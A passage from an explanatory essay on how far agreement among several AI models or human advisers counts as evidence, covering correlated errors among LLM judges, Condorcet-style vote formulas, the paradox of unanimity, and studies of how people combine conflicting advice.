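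Adding more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the first three of these tasks and found that together they were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges. The figure also depends on what the panel is for. The 32 models reproduced the full range of human opinion, including minority views, as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did, depending on the task.

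### Links between companies

Kohli's panel gives little support to the idea that different companies' models err independently. Pairs from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

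In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared errors that question difficulty can't explain. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro. For each pair of models, they rated a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models failed it, then estimated how likely each of the two was to fail a question that hard. Multiplying those two probabilities gives the expected rate of joint failure, and any excess is evidence of dependence. Joint failures on easy questions count for more because they are less likely to be due to chance. They also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option, adjusting for how often the other models chose it.

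The strongest link on both measures was between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of Meta's model. The next strongest link on joint failures was between an older Llama and a model from Alibaba. On matching wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as close to GPT-4o as the smaller GPT-4o mini was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 were also linked. These results can't establish the cause, which might be shared training text, or one company training its model on another's output.

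Kuai and colleagues' results may also understate the problem, because they used the models' own failures to measure difficulty. A blind spot shared by all 18 models would make a question look hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5 per cent with a finer scale. The patient should worry most about questions that people find easy but every AI system gets wrong, and only Kohli's approach can detect them.

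### Choosing models for their differences

If a model's maker is a poor guide to how its errors differ from those of other models, one could instead test the available models and pick those that disagree most. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested this approach on all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models from a set of 30. Kim compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote with that of its best member on 356 MMLU-Pro questions.

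In Donghwan Kim's study, groups of three models that disagreed more gained less from voting, because weak models disagree with everyone. One of the five diversity measures, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, was almost perfectly correlated (0.99) with the models' average error rate, so choosing a panel for diversity on that measure would mean choosing bad models. After Kim controlled for accuracy, the only consistent pattern was that groups gained less when their members were wrong together more often.

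A majority of three beat its best member in only 10 per cent of groups, although in every group some member correctly answered questions that the best member got wrong. This comparison favours the best member, because the same questions were used to choose it and to score it. When Donghwan Kim chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the majority on the other half, the majority won in 19 per cent of groups.

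Careful selection can improve a panel somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them, all ranked in the top six, with models ranked 15th or lower. The new panels' errors were considerably more varied, and their majority answers were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The models they removed had largely duplicated one another. Finding such swaps takes a set of questions with known answers, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

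### Different makers, repeated samples and roles

A user can also get several opinions from one model by asking it the same question repeatedly. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared asking one model repeatedly with asking different models. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 estimated weights from 100 photographs of people and 100 of small objects. Each model answered 75 times per photograph, 15 times at each of five temperatures, and also answered at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness.

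Combining repeated answers from one model was barely more accurate than using its answer at temperature zero. Combining the three models helped much more, and the median of their temperature-zero answers did about as well as the median of all 225 varied answers. A model that misjudges weight will misjudge it in much the same way each time, so combining its answers removes the random part of the error but leaves the bias. Different models can have opposite biases. For one photograph, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2 tended to guess too low and Llama 3.2 too high, so their answers fell on both sides of the true weight.

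Across these tasks and a third, guessing product prices, the median of the three models beat 68 per cent of individual answers. That is fairly easy to achieve, because the middle of three answers is never the furthest from the truth. All three models are also small and old, and estimating weights from photographs is an unusual task.

The forecasting experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, in which Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace, used stronger models and shows that combining models from different companies doesn't always help much. Mixing forecasts from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a model that the researchers had trained to forecast gained about 2.7 points. That model was a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so it came from the same company as GPT-5 but added more than Google's model did. Using the same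 model more than once can also help, since the best team of five included two forecasts from the specially trained model.

Another option is to give one model several roles, such as a radiologist, then a surgeon, then a sceptic. This changes the model's instructions but not its knowledge. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product labels for online shops, gives an idea of how much new instructions can add. Its panel had 21 combinations of model and prompt. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so three judges from one family would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, and three from different families to about 1.8. The whole panel was equivalent to 2.6 independent judges, although here it did outperform every individual judge.

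Prompts that ask for a different method might have more effect than these did. Kohli leaves open whether personas would make judges less alike. But when Kohli told all nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated, and the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.94. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature for the whole panel made almost no difference.

### When advisers read each other's answers first

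Some tools let AI systems see each other's answers before the user gets any advice. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether this improves the advice, on 202 yes-or-no questions from the same forecasting tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Three models each gave a probability, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then revised their own. The group's forecast was the median.

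Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of these models. Schneider and Schramm prepared three pieces of background information for each question, and gave either all three to every model or a different one to each. They scored the forecasts by log loss, which penalises a forecast more the less probability it gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.693.

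| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Discussion seems to have helped different models a little and copies of the same model not at all. This makes sense if a copy's reasoning rarely contains anything the model wouldn't have thought of itself. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been if Schneider and Schramm had corrected for running four tests. They also did not directly test whether different models gained more than copies.

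The experiment was meant to test whether advisers with different information can pool it, but it could not test this because the information was of little use. Even before any discussion, models that received the information forecast no better than models without it.

Even if discussion makes each answer slightly better, it makes agreement harder to interpret. Three systems that reach the same answer separately have each attempted the question themselves, but if they agree only after reading each other's reasoning, two of them may have adopted the third's mistake. Discussion doesn't always bring AI systems closer to agreement, however. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) measured how far apart group members were in their answers to an opinion survey. Human groups started at about 18.8 and moved closer as they talked. AI groups started at about 6.5, or 9.5 if they mixed model families, and stayed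 there or drifted slightly apart. These were differences of opinion rather than errors, but they suggest that AI systems' views are alike before discussion. A tool that lets its advisers confer could show the user their answers from before and after, since the earlier ones are better evidence of independent agreement.

### Three popular assistants that agree

Suppose the patient asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini her question separately, and all three give the same answer. Kohli's panel included a model from each of these families, and the pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52. The average correlation is 0.57, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent advisers.

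Their agreement is still some evidence that they are right, though three matching answers are weaker evidence than nine. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. But they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of the unanimous cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02 per cent.

Companies have since replaced the models in that panel with newer ones, which may differ more from one another. *NIBench* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could judge whether brain-imaging data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undecided. Each model was right 73.1 per cent of the time and made 29 errors. Claude was too certain in 18 of its errors and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22. At least 11 of each model's errors were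 therefore ones the other did not make. A definite verdict from both is more reassuring than one from two models that both tend to overstate the evidence.

Recent models also seem to differ more on substance than on style. In *K-Bench* (2026), models from OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba graded 1,602 attempts at scientific tasks. Pairs of graders scored within a point of each other 91 per cent of the time on how well an attempt communicated its results, but only 60 per cent on its scientific accuracy. There was no answer key to show which grader was right, so this is evidence of disagreement rather than of error diversity.

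Neither result measures how correlated the errors of today's assistants are, and Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes is a reason to doubt that the correlation is low. Unless the patient has evidence about her particular kind of question, she should count three matching answers as more than one opinion but probably less than two. A fourth assistant whose errors were as closely correlated with the others' would add little, raising the panel's worth from 1.4 independent advisers to about 1.5.

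## What agreement and disagreement are worth as evidence

An ideal reasoner who knew how accurate the patient's three systems were, and how often they were wrong together, could calculate from their answers how likely she is to have a tumour. The calculation is simplest when the systems err independently.

### Three independent advisers

Three independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time are all right on 34.3 per cent of yes-or-no questions and all wrong on 2.7 per cent. They therefore agree on 37 per cent of questions, and when they agree they are right 92.7 per cent of the time (0.343/0.37). On the other 63 per cent they split two to one, and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, so a two-to-one majority is no stronger evidence than a single adviser's answer.

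Agreement among advisers is informative only when they could have disagreed. If three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, they are nearly 13 times as likely to all agree on the right answer as on the wrong one. Three copies of one such adviser always agree, so their agreement leaves the chance that they are right at 70 per cent.

Suppose the patient can also consult a radiologist who is right on 95 per cent of scans, and equally accurate on those where the systems disagree. If the patient consults the radiologist only when the systems disagree, she gets the right answer on about 94 per cent of all scans. If she instead uses one system and consults the radiologist on the same number of scans, chosen at random, she gets the right answer on about 86 per cent.

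### Counting the votes

Condorcet also found a formula for the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives it from Bayes's theorem. If each adviser is right with probability p and the majority leads by m votes, the probability is:

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. A two-to-one split is worth the same as one vote, so when p is 0.7 its majority is right 70 per cent of the time. A vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

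The formula assumes that both answers were equally likely before the vote. List's more general version includes the prior probability, r, of the answer that the majority chose:

r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

If only 1 per cent of scans like the patient's show a tumour, three independent reports of a tumour raise the probability that she has one to just 11 per cent. Three reports of no tumour make it 99.9 per cent likely that she has none. Unanimous panels are right 92.7 per cent of the time overall, but nearly all of their correct answers are "no tumour".

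List also shows that the margin alone does not determine the strength of the evidence if advisers are better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose each system detects 60 per cent of tumours and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy scans. A report of a tumour then multiplies the odds of a tumour by 6 (0.6/0.1), while a report of none divides them by only 2.25 (0.9/0.4). If one system reports a tumour and two report none, the single report outweighs the other two, and the odds of a tumour rise slightly.

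The patient probably doesn't know how accurate her advisers are on scans like hers. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) first treat every accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent as equally likely, then use the votes to judge both how hard the question is and which answer is right. Under this assumption, a 10 to 0 majority is right with a probability of 99.95 per cent. A 56 to 44 majority has a larger margin but is right with a probability of only 88.4 per cent, because the close vote suggests that the question is hard.

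The same method gives 75 per cent for one adviser alone, 93.8 per cent for three who agree and 68.8 per cent for the majority in a two-to-one split. A patient who starts with one opinion, asks for two more and gets a split should therefore be slightly less confident than if she had stopped at one.

### Why good panels split

Sasahara and colleagues studied how often the user of a panel sees it divide. They define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side. A lone dissenter can affect people differently from a shared minority, and a minority of two is the smallest that one adviser's mistake can't explain. For K independent advisers, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the probability of visible dissent is:

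P = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The formula subtracts from 1 the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. Both probabilities approach zero as the panel grows, because a larger panel of imperfect advisers is less likely to make no more than one mistake. Visible dissent therefore becomes almost certain unless the advisers are perfectly accurate. In a panel of 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the user sees a split on about 61 per cent of questions.

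| Accuracy of each adviser | Majority of 5 is right | Panel of 5 splits visibly | Majority of 14 is right | Panel of 14 splits visibly | Panel size at which a split first becomes as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 57.6% | 77.1% | 99.2% | 6 |
| 70% | 83.7% | 44.1% | 93.8% | 95.3% | 14 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 25.6% | 99.3% | 80.2% | never |
| 90% | 99.1% | 8.1% | 99.99% | 41.5% | never |

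The smallest panel in which a split is as likely as a correct majority has 32 members at 75 per cent accuracy and 14 at 70 per cent. These sizes assume that a coin toss settles ties. If a tie counts as a failure, the figure for 70 per cent accuracy falls to 10.

The two probabilities switch order only when accuracy is below 4/5, as a rough calculation shows. If a large panel has no visible split, the most likely reason is that nearly all its advisers are right, and the probability of this shrinks roughly like pᴷ. A wrong majority is most likely to be narrow. There are about 2ᴷ ways for the votes to fall nearly evenly, each with a probability of about (pq)ᴷᐟ², so the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ. The probability of visible dissent therefore approaches 1 faster than the probability of a correct majority if p < 2√(pq). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives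 p < 4q, or p < 4/5.

A panel can be both split and correct, so reaching the crossover does not mean that the panel is failing. With 14 advisers at 70 per cent accuracy, the panel is both split and correct on 89 per cent of questions. Larger panels are still more accurate, and Sasahara and colleagues say that the crossover is not a reason to stop adding advisers. They propose it as a guide for choosing panel sizes in experiments.

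The 4/5 boundary is also hard to apply to real systems, because it assumes that all advisers are equally accurate on every question. If each adviser is right 51 per cent of the time on the harder half of the questions and 89 per cent on the easier half, average accuracy is 70 per cent. A panel of 14 then has a correct majority on 76.5 per cent of questions and splits visibly on 73.2 per cent, the reverse of the order in the table. Unequal skill among advisers has a similar effect. When half the advisers are right 99.9 per cent of the time and half 55 per cent, their average accuracy is below 4/5, but a correct majority is still more likely than a split in every panel that Sasahara and colleagues checked, up to 400 advisers.

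### Trusting a narrow majority less

Before anyone sees the votes, the majority of 14 independent advisers who are each 70 per cent accurate has a 0.938 probability of being right. If the vote is 8 to 6, that probability falls to 0.845. A decision-maker who trusts this majority less than usual is responding correctly to the evidence, so an experimenter would be wrong to count any reluctance to follow it as underreliance.

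A vote of 10 to 4 should have the opposite effect. Its majority is right with a probability of 0.994, which is higher than the panel's average. One should expect about four dissenters among 14 advisers who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the advisers' accuracy is unknown, Romeijn and Atkinson's method gives 0.94 for the 10 to 4 vote and 0.70 for the 8 to 6 vote.

If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, they will all agree on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. Someone who sees such a panel agree repeatedly should conclude that the questions are easier than average or that the advisers are not independent.

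### When advisers fail together

Sasahara and colleagues simulated how dependence among advisers affects a panel. Each adviser's score on a question combined a random part shared by all the advisers with a random part of its own. An adviser was wrong if its score passed a cut-off, set so that each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. They tried correlations of 0.2 and 0.5 between the scores, which correspond to correlations of only about 0.12 and 0.32 between the errors. Both are lower than the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine AI judges.

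In simulated panels of 14 advisers, the share of questions with visible dissent fell from 95 per cent when advisers were independent to 82.5 per cent when the correlation between their scores was 0.2, and to 63 per cent when it was 0.5. Independent panels of about nine and about seven advisers, respectively, would split as often. Correlation also made unanimous errors far more common. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong on about 1 question in 20 million, but the simulated panels were all wrong on about 1 in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1 in 66 at 0.5.

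A cruder model shows what this means for a panel of three. Suppose that on some questions the three systems behave as copies of one another, and on the rest they are independent. The correlation between their errors then equals the share of questions on which they behave as copies. Each system is again right 70 per cent of the time:

| Error correlation | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous panel is right | Majority is right overall |
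|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 49.6% | 83.5% | 76.7% |
| 0.57 | 72.9% | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The average correlation between the GPT, Claude and Gemini models in Kohli's panel is 0.57. If the patient's systems were like the ones in this model and had the same correlation, three matching answers would raise her confidence only from 70 to 75 per cent.

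Advisers can also depend on each other in ways that make the majority more reliable when the panel splits than when it is unanimous. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of three in which all are right on 50 per cent of questions, exactly two are right on 30 per cent and none is right on 20 per cent. Each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.52. Yet the majority is right on 80 per cent of questions, slightly more than if the advisers were independent. When this panel is unanimous it is right 71 per cent of the time, and when it splits the majority is always right. Someone who knew only the advisers' accuracy and correlation could not tell that the panel is more reliable when it splits.

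Real systems can come close to the case of three copies. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, answer each question from a set of medical exams eight times. All eight answers matched on 59 per cent of the questions, and 13.4 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level test, the answers matched on 29 per cent of questions, and 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong. The model was repeating systematic errors, so asking it again would only have produced more agreement.

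Wang and colleagues tried to expose mistakes in unanimous answers by searching for documents that contradicted each answer and then asking the model again. Across three exams, the majority answer changed in 14 to 26.5 per cent of cases where the unanimous answer had been wrong, but in only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of cases where it had been right. On the first exam, telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers.

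The check is better at raising doubt than at removing it. With neutral instructions, the model abandoned 12 per cent of its wrong answers on the first exam and 3.6 per cent of its right ones. An abandoned answer therefore had about a 34 per cent chance of being wrong, up from 13.4 per cent before the check, while one it kept still had about a 12 per cent chance. Larger models may respond differently.

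Agreement between different models can be much stronger evidence. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used five AI judges to assess how AI agents handle risk, and checked them against reference labels on 243 samples. The judges were unanimous on 86 samples and right on 84 of them, or 97.7 per cent. On the 140 samples where only a majority agreed, even the best single judge was right 60.7 per cent of the time. For this panel, a split vote was a good reason to have a person review the case.

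### When unanimity weakens the case

Under ancient Jewish law, a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin court voted guilty. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, argue that this rule has a sound statistical basis, because unanimous agreement can result from a hidden failure that makes every source give the same answer whatever the truth is. Even if such a failure is rare, each further matching answer makes it a more plausible explanation for the agreement.

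Their simplest example is a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy, with equal probability. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But 1 per cent of pots came from makers who added the element to their clay, and these pots test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Five positive tests in a row make a British origin about 95 per cent likely. After ten the probability falls to 90 per cent, and after twenty to 62 per cent, because a normal British pot would almost certainly have tested negative at least once by then.

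The test is as accurate as the 70 per cent advisers, so the same figures apply to the patient if 1 scan in 100 has a smudge that makes any system report a tumour 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is one. The smudge hardly matters with a panel of three. If all three report a tumour, they have a 91.1 per cent chance of being right, compared with 92.7 per cent if no scans were smudged. If 1 scan in 10 were smudged, the chance would fall to 79.7 per cent, and a fourth matching report would lower it slightly.

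Gunn and colleagues also apply the idea to police line-ups. They estimate from an earlier experiment that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They assume that witnesses in a biased line-up pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1 line-up in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. Even if only 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

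A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, called the conclusions mostly reasonable if a bit exaggerated. It objected to a news report's claim that as more witnesses agree, their accuracy falls until it is no better than a guess, and suggested that this depended on an assumption of independence. The model does assume that witnesses in a fair line-up are independent, each with a 52 per cent chance of recognising the culprit, so 23 witnesses would all do so only about once in three million times. It also assumes that a biased line-up reveals nothing about guilt. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty test still carries some information, confidence falls at first and then rises as results accumulate.

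The paradox is therefore strongest for large panels of weak advisers. Fourteen independent systems that are each right 95 per cent of the time would all be right on about half of questions, so their unanimity would not be suspicious. The paradox also gives the patient no reason to prefer a split among her three systems.

A more relevant limit for her is that all three systems read the same scan. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who interpret shared evidence independently. Adding jurors brings the majority closer to the best possible reading of the evidence, but the evidence itself may be misleading. If a tumour was as likely as not before the scan, and the best possible reading would be wrong on 5 per cent of scans with a tumour and 5 per cent of scans without one, no number of unanimous systems can justify more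 than 95 per cent confidence. Past a certain point, a second scan or a biopsy would help more than another AI system.

### Questions with more than two answers

Agreement is usually stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose three independent advisers, each with 70 per cent accuracy, answer a question with ten options, and any adviser who errs picks at random among the nine wrong ones. If all three agree, they are right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.7 per cent on a yes-or-no question. If exactly two agree, those two are right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent on a yes-or-no question.

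Real advisers' wrong answers are less scattered than that. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) calculates how often a panel agrees on the same wrong answer by multiplying the probability that all M advisers are wrong by sᴹ, where s is the probability that an adviser who is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. If s is 0.5, four advisers who are all wrong will all give that answer 1 time in 16. If s is 0.9, they will do so about two times in three.

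Liu tested four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). All four gave the same wrong answer to 0.4 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, 3 per cent of the GPQA science questions and 14.3 per cent of a sample from MMLU-Pro. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on the mathematics problems, 76.9 per cent on GPQA and 70.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Agreement was therefore very strong evidence of a correct answer in mathematics, but much weaker evidence in the other two tests.

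Agreement was still informative on GPQA, even though the panel's most common answer was right only 36.9 per cent of the time overall. That score is surprisingly low, since the models Yang and Wang compared each scored above 60 per cent on the same test. Something about Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' scores, so the GPQA figures could understate how informative their agreement normally is.

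Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out how much agreement would guarantee that the most common answer is right. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of an adviser's errors, then in the long run only the right answer can get more than half of the votes. On yes-or-no questions, a single wrong answer accounts for all the errors, so no level of agreement guarantees that the most common answer is right.

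Researchers drew the same data in eight styles and asked three chart-reading models the same question about each version. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer typically accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of its errors. Agreement would have to exceed that share to guarantee a correct answer, and in half of these cases it would have to be higher still.

### Showing the votes

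All these calculations assume the question has a right answer that someone could eventually check. AI systems can agree even when human experts can't. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested AI models on how urgently patients need care, and included 217 ambiguous cases. In 91.2 per cent of these cases, more than half of the pooled answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same level of urgency. Human raters were comparably certain in only 8.3 per cent. A patient who saw only the AI panel's agreement would not know that clinicians might disagree about her case.

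*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar gap when three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for pupils in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. The models also agreed with one another more than the two human raters had before discussing their answers. This suggests that the models misread the sessions in similar ways, though the human labels are also judgements.

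Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three ways of presenting a panel's answers to a question that does have a right answer:

- each adviser's answer on its own
- the answers together with the margin and an estimate of how likely the majority is to be right
- a single combined answer with an estimate of confidence, and the full set of votes for anyone who wants to look

Each version would also explain how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. The proposed study would compare how accurately people decide, how well their trust matches the evidence in the votes, and how much effort they need to make sense of the answers. If one adviser warns of a serious danger, the proposal recommends keeping that warning visible even when the system shows a single combined answer. For a patient, one system's report of a tumour may be worth following up even if two others found nothing.

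A confidence estimate could itself mislead her if the designers calculated it as though the advisers were independent. For three systems that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the display would show a 92.7 per cent chance that a unanimous answer is right, when the true figure might be nearer 75. The designers would need to test the panel on questions with known answers and report how often it was right after similar votes.

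Sasahara and colleagues have no data on how people respond to any of these displays. They assume that people who see more dissent are at least as likely to reject a correct majority, and leave testing this to later experiments. A user who treats every split as a bad sign would wrongly lose confidence in a 10 to 4 majority, and it is not yet clear whether an on-screen explanation would prevent that.

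## How people use advice that conflicts

People are not ideal reasoners, so a calculation cannot show how well they interpret agreement among advisers. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with human advisers, or with estimates shown on a screen with little more than a label.

People seem to want diverse advisers but trust them less when they disagree. The Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals* describes ongoing research on this by Bruce Mei, Jack Soll and Rick Larrick. Participants imagined owning a retail company and had four consultants to help them predict its value a year later. The consultants came either from four different fields, such as finance and operations, or all from the same one. Participants who saw only the consultants' expertise said they would rely more on the mixed group. But those who saw only the predictions were more willing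 to trust consultants who gave similar answers, and the mixed group's answers varied more. Soll thinks people value different perspectives but don't expect the disagreement that comes with them. Someone who deliberately consults three different AI models, then loses faith in them because they differ, would be making the same mistake.

### When two advisers clash

In *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, Sniezek and Buckley (1995) gave decision-makers two advisers' answers to questions with two options. Some participants answered each question before seeing the advice, and some saw the question and the advice together. The rest had to choose from the advice alone, without seeing the question. Those who answered first were the most accurate, although they changed their minds less often than those who saw the question and advice together.

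One reason a first answer may help is that the decision-maker can fall back on it when her advisers disagree. Suppose each of two advisers is right 70 per cent of the time, she is right 60 per cent of the time, and all three err independently. The advisers agree on 58 per cent of questions. If she follows them when they agree and keeps her own answer when they disagree, she is right 74.2 per cent of the time. If she has no answer of her own and tosses a coin when they disagree, she is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she had followed just one adviser.

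When two equally good advisers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to fall back on one's own view. People seem to do something similar with numerical estimates, even though conflicting estimates don't cancel each other out. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, describe earlier studies in which people who received inconsistent information put less weight on all of it. They also cite evidence that open disagreement among experts about a health risk lowers the public's trust in every expert, and people who stop trusting their advisers have only their own opinion to rely on.

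Yaniv and Milyavsky cite a 2005 report in *Nature* that India had banned rival monsoon forecasts from the internet "to stop the public being confused by conflicting forecasts". A farmer who saw only one forecast would be less confused, but would have no way of knowing that forecasters disagreed about the coming season.

### Ignoring the answers furthest from one's own

Yaniv and Milyavsky tested how people combine several conflicting estimates. Students guessed the dates of 24 historical events from the previous 300 years. They then saw their own guesses again beside two, four or eight others, drawn at random from a pool of 90 guesses by other students. They could revise their answers, and earned a bonus for each final answer with a below-average error.

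| Guesses from others | Participants | Reduction in average error | Share of first guesses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 27% | 38% |
| 4 | 61 | 28% | 39% |
| 8 | 54 | 33% | 40% |

The advice helped a great deal, even though the advisers knew no more than the participants. With two advisers, the average error fell from 70.4 years to 51.7, and 51 of the 55 participants became more accurate. But participants kept nearly two fifths of their first guesses, fewer than 5 per cent of which were right. All three groups would have done better by taking the median of all the guesses, including their own.

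To find out what participants were doing, Yaniv and Milyavsky compared the final answers with those that various simple rules would have produced. For people with four or eight advisers, the best match was a rule that drops the one or two guesses furthest from the person's own and averages the rest. They call this egocentric trimming. (With only two advisers, the median matched slightly better.)

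Suppose a student guesses 1850 for an event that happened in 1900, and four advisers say 1840, 1860, 1910 and 1920. If she drops the two guesses furthest from hers and averages the rest, she gets 1850 again, because she has discarded the two that would have moved her closer to 1900. Averaging all five guesses gives 1876, which cuts her error from 50 years to 24.

In a second experiment, 75 participants each received two estimates that the computer had generated from their own first answer, one close to it and one further away. On average, they put 71 per cent of the weight on their own answer, compared with a third if they had weighted all three estimates equally. The more knowledgeable half put 83 per cent on their own answer and the less knowledgeable half 60 per cent, so people took some account of how much they knew.

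The advice affected accuracy much more when both estimates pointed in the same direction than when they conflicted. Participants' errors shrank by 15 per cent when both estimates pointed towards the truth and grew by 20 per cent when both pointed away from it. When the estimates pointed in opposite directions, accuracy changed by 3 per cent at most.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people give a single piece of advice less weight the further it lies from their own opinion. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. They can recall evidence that fits advice close to their own view, so more distant advice seems unsupported.

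### Dropping the odd one out

Dropping a distant estimate can sometimes help. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, participants with four or eight advisers would have been more accurate if they had removed the estimates furthest from the group's instead of those furthest from their own. Students guessing dates are occasionally wrong by a century or more, and one such guess can distort an average. If one guess in ten is wildly wrong, a group of four advisers will include at least one such guess about 34 per cent of the time. Removing an estimate didn't help participants with only two advisers, presumably because too few estimates were left.

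People do discount outlying advice when they have no opinion of their own to protect. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) had participants combine forecasts of the next day's temperature for places in the UK. The experimenters didn't name the places, so participants couldn't have their own views. Participants relied heavily on discounting the outlying forecast. The main study then gave them feedback on whether the outlier was worth considering. This feedback easily strengthened their tendency to discount it but was less effective at weakening that tendency.

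Discounting the outlier suits forecasts that contain occasional wild errors, but it could be dangerous for the patient with the scan. If her systems often miss tumours but rarely report one that isn't there, a single report of a tumour can outweigh two reports of none. If she discounted the outlier by default, she would ignore the most informative answer, and the Harries study suggests that she might be slow to learn otherwise from experience.

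### Picking one answer instead of averaging

One reason people don't average conflicting estimates is that they underestimate how much averaging helps. Larrick and Soll (2006) tested this in four experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. Many participants believed that the average of two estimates would be as far off as the individual estimates are on average, which is true only when both estimates are too high or both are too low.

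Larrick and Soll found that fewer people made this mistake when estimates bracketed the truth more often, or when the presentation made bracketing easier to see. They also suggested that people have few chances to learn the benefits of averaging from experience. A traveller who picks one estimate finds out how far off it was, but has little reason to work out how far off the average would have been.

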